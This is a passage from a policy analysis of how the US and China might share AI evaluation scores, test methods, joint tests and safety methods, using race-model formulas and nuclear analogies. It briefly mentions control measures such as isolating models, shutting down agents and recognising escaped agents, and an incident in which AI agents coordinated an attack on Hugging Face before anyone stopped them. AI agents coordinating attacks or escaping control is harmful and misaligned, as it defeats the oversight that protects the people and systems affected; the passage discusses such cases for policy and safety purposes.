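Scores reveal the most about a lead. Suppose the two governments agreed on a set of tasks with a difficulty of 1,000 on the scale that CAISI used for DeepSeek V4 Pro. That model, at 800, would solve about 24% of them, and GPT-5.5, at 1,260, would solve about 82%. Anybody who knew the percentage p could work backwards:

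ability = 1,000 + 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

An exact score therefore reveals the exact gap, but a statement that a model solves more than half of the tasks reveals only that its ability is above 1,000.

A yes-or-no answer reveals less, but it can cause more alarm because it changes at the moment the other side most fears. Suppose Washington told Beijing that an unreleased American model could now break into a defended company network without human help. Chinese officials could use the news to repair their systems. They could also conclude that the model would soon be used against them. The watching state in Bas and Coe's nuclear model reaches the same conclusion when it learns that its rival has entered the last stage.

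The same result could tempt the other side, since Chinese developers would learn that training for cyberattacks works and thieves would learn which model was worth stealing. A poor Chinese score could persuade an American planner that China could not respond in kind. Results about biological weapons are probably safer to share than results about hacking. A model that helps amateurs make a pathogen threatens both countries, and a government gains little from letting its own amateurs have it, whereas a model that hacks well is useful to the government that owns it.

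Sharing test scores could also weaken political support for the talks. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in an American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve the discussions. A shared score showing a near tie might take that confidence away and, if the race models are right, would also make both sides less careful.

Explaining test methods reveals almost nothing about who is ahead. Officials could compare how long they test a model, whether its safeguards are on, how hard they try to draw out its abilities, and how they report uncertainty. This would help both sides understand conflicting rankings. Chinese readers might also trust CAISI's reports more if they knew how its private tests worked.

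Sharing the tests themselves is riskier than sharing results, because a developer can train a model on tasks it has seen. Sharing a hacking test that can be marked automatically is worse, because a developer could use it to train a model to hack through reinforcement learning, which needs a large supply of such problems. Governments should share descriptions of these tests and a few worked examples, but keep the full sets private.

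Bessent's plan to compare testing before release belongs in this category. So does Gilad Abiri's suggestion, in his 2026 Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, that the US–China AI dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. Washington would have some difficulty with this, because American officials would be explaining to Beijing review criteria that they have kept from their allies.

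How much joint testing reveals depends on the model. If American and Chinese institutes both tested an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, neither would learn anything about the other's secret models, but they would find out whether their methods gave the same results. American, British and Singaporean institutes did this in 2024 with an open model from Meta. Joint tests of an unreleased model would reveal far more, but they would also let foreign testers put thousands of questions to it, and the answers could be used to train a rival model, a technique called distillation. Neither government is likely to allow such tests soon.

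Selective reporting is the main way an exchange of scores would fail. A government that wanted to look strong could report only its best results, and one that wanted to avoid new export controls could report results from a model its testers had not pushed hard. Once a model was on sale, the other side could run its own tests, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and catch some of this. If a government stopped reporting a result it had reported regularly for a year, that would be another sign of selective reporting. The two sides could make selection harder by fixing the list of tests before anyone ran them.

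### Sharing safety methods

Safety methods include ways of isolating a model during tests, watching what agents do, shutting them down, and making a model refuse to help with weapons. The race model of Emery-Xu and colleagues can be used to estimate what sharing them would achieve. If a new method lowers the cost of full precautions from one unit of performance to c, two equal states choose a safety level of

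s = 2 / (c × m × η)

up to a maximum of 1, with decisiveness *m* and enmity η as before. Suppose the method halves the cost, decisiveness is 6 and enmity is 0.9. The risk of disaster is 63% if neither state has the method, about 42% if one keeps it to itself, and 26% if both have it.

Shared methods also work better when capabilities stay private. In the model, halving the cost of precautions has the same effect as doubling μ, the range of possible capabilities. At enmity of 0.9 and μ of 1.44, when the better performer always wins, the risk falls from about 49% to 28% if the states know each other's capabilities, and to 15% if each knows only its own. On this evidence, a government that had to choose between giving its rival safety methods and giving it scores would do better to give it the methods.

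The exception is when the better performer always wins and the gap is 0.1. A leader that keeps the method to itself then chooses safety of 0.25, and one that shares it chooses 0.22. Sharing would let the laggard overtake while giving up less safety, so the leader has to hurry slightly more. Both safety levels are still about twice what the leader would choose without the method.

A more serious objection is that some safety work also makes models better. Researchers interested in safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training. The method then helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use. A laggard that received such a method would become safer, but it would also catch up. If precautions take 12 months and the leader is nine months ahead, the formula used earlier gives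 the leader a safety level of 0.83. That level would stay the same if a shared method cut the precautions to six months but also let the laggard close half the gap. If the laggard closed more than half, sharing would make the leader less careful.

When the US and China share a safety method, the effect on the gap between their AI capabilities matters as much as the effect on safety, and it varies by method. Ways of isolating test environments, recognising escaped agents and keeping logs that agents cannot forge do little to improve a model's abilities. Training methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it more useful. Methods for protecting weights from theft raise a different problem, because American spies might prefer that Chinese laboratories did not have them.

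Nuclear history has examples of both sharing safety methods and withholding them. In the 1960s American officials spoke publicly about the electronic locks on their nuclear weapons, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. In the 1990s the United States reportedly refused a Chinese request for the same technology because officials feared that sharing it would reveal too much about American warheads.

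Much safety research is already public, and Chinese and American laboratories can read it equally easily. An exchange between governments would add most if it covered what companies don't publish, especially methods that failed. After the Hugging Face attack, for instance, developers in both countries could have benefited from a detailed account of how the agents coordinated and why nobody stopped them sooner.

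Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends frequent contact between technical experts in government agencies, who would exchange information and research on assessing and reducing model risks but would not negotiate. They might eventually discuss limits on releasing models, once the two sides had built some trust, but export controls would stay in separate talks. The Chinese experts are likely to care a good deal about export controls, but if the two sides had to settle those first, the technical exchanges would probably never begin.

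If an exchange of safety methods failed, the failure would probably be hard to notice. One side might share only old or published work, or send experts whose real task was to collect intelligence. The other side could check whether the first side's laboratories used the methods it recommended, and whether its experts' questions kept moving from how a company monitors its models to how it trains them.

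### Which fears these measures address

The table compares the options by the three fears that a disclosure might relieve or worsen.

| What one side shares | Fear of surprise | Help in catching up | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings and answers to questions | Much less fear of a misread accident, no change in fear of a hidden lead | Almost none | That a safeguard failed |
| Scores on dangerous tasks | Less if the rival had overestimated, more if it had underestimated | Shows what is possible | The size of the lead, and who would struggle to respond |
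| Descriptions of test methods | Little by themselves, but later scores become easier to believe | Little, unless the full tests go with them | What the sender worries about |
| Joint tests of a released model | Little | Almost none | Almost nothing |
| Joint tests of an unreleased model | Most of all, in either direction | Some, through access | The lead and the model's behaviour |
| Safety methods | Less fear that the rival will lose control | From almost none to a great deal | Gaps in the sender's safeguards |

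Incident warnings are the easiest kind of sharing to justify, but they don't reduce the fear that drives most spending, which is that the other side is secretly ahead. To reduce that fear, a government would have to try riskier kinds of sharing. It could start with test methods and joint tests of released models, and consider sharing test scores only once both sides trusted each other's tests.

The two governments also want different things from the dialogue. Washington wants to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks and the alleged distillation of American models, according to Chen. Beijing wants agreed definitions, reporting rules and a larger role in governing AI. If American officials used meetings about incidents mainly to complain about distillation, Chinese officials would probably send people instructed to deny it, and the engineers on both sides would have little to do.

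The December summit in Miami may show early on how durable the arrangement is. AsiaOne expects the fate of the tariff truce to depend on that meeting. If the truce collapses and the duty officers still answer each other's test messages, the incident channel will have survived the kind of dispute that has stopped communication on the two countries' military lines.
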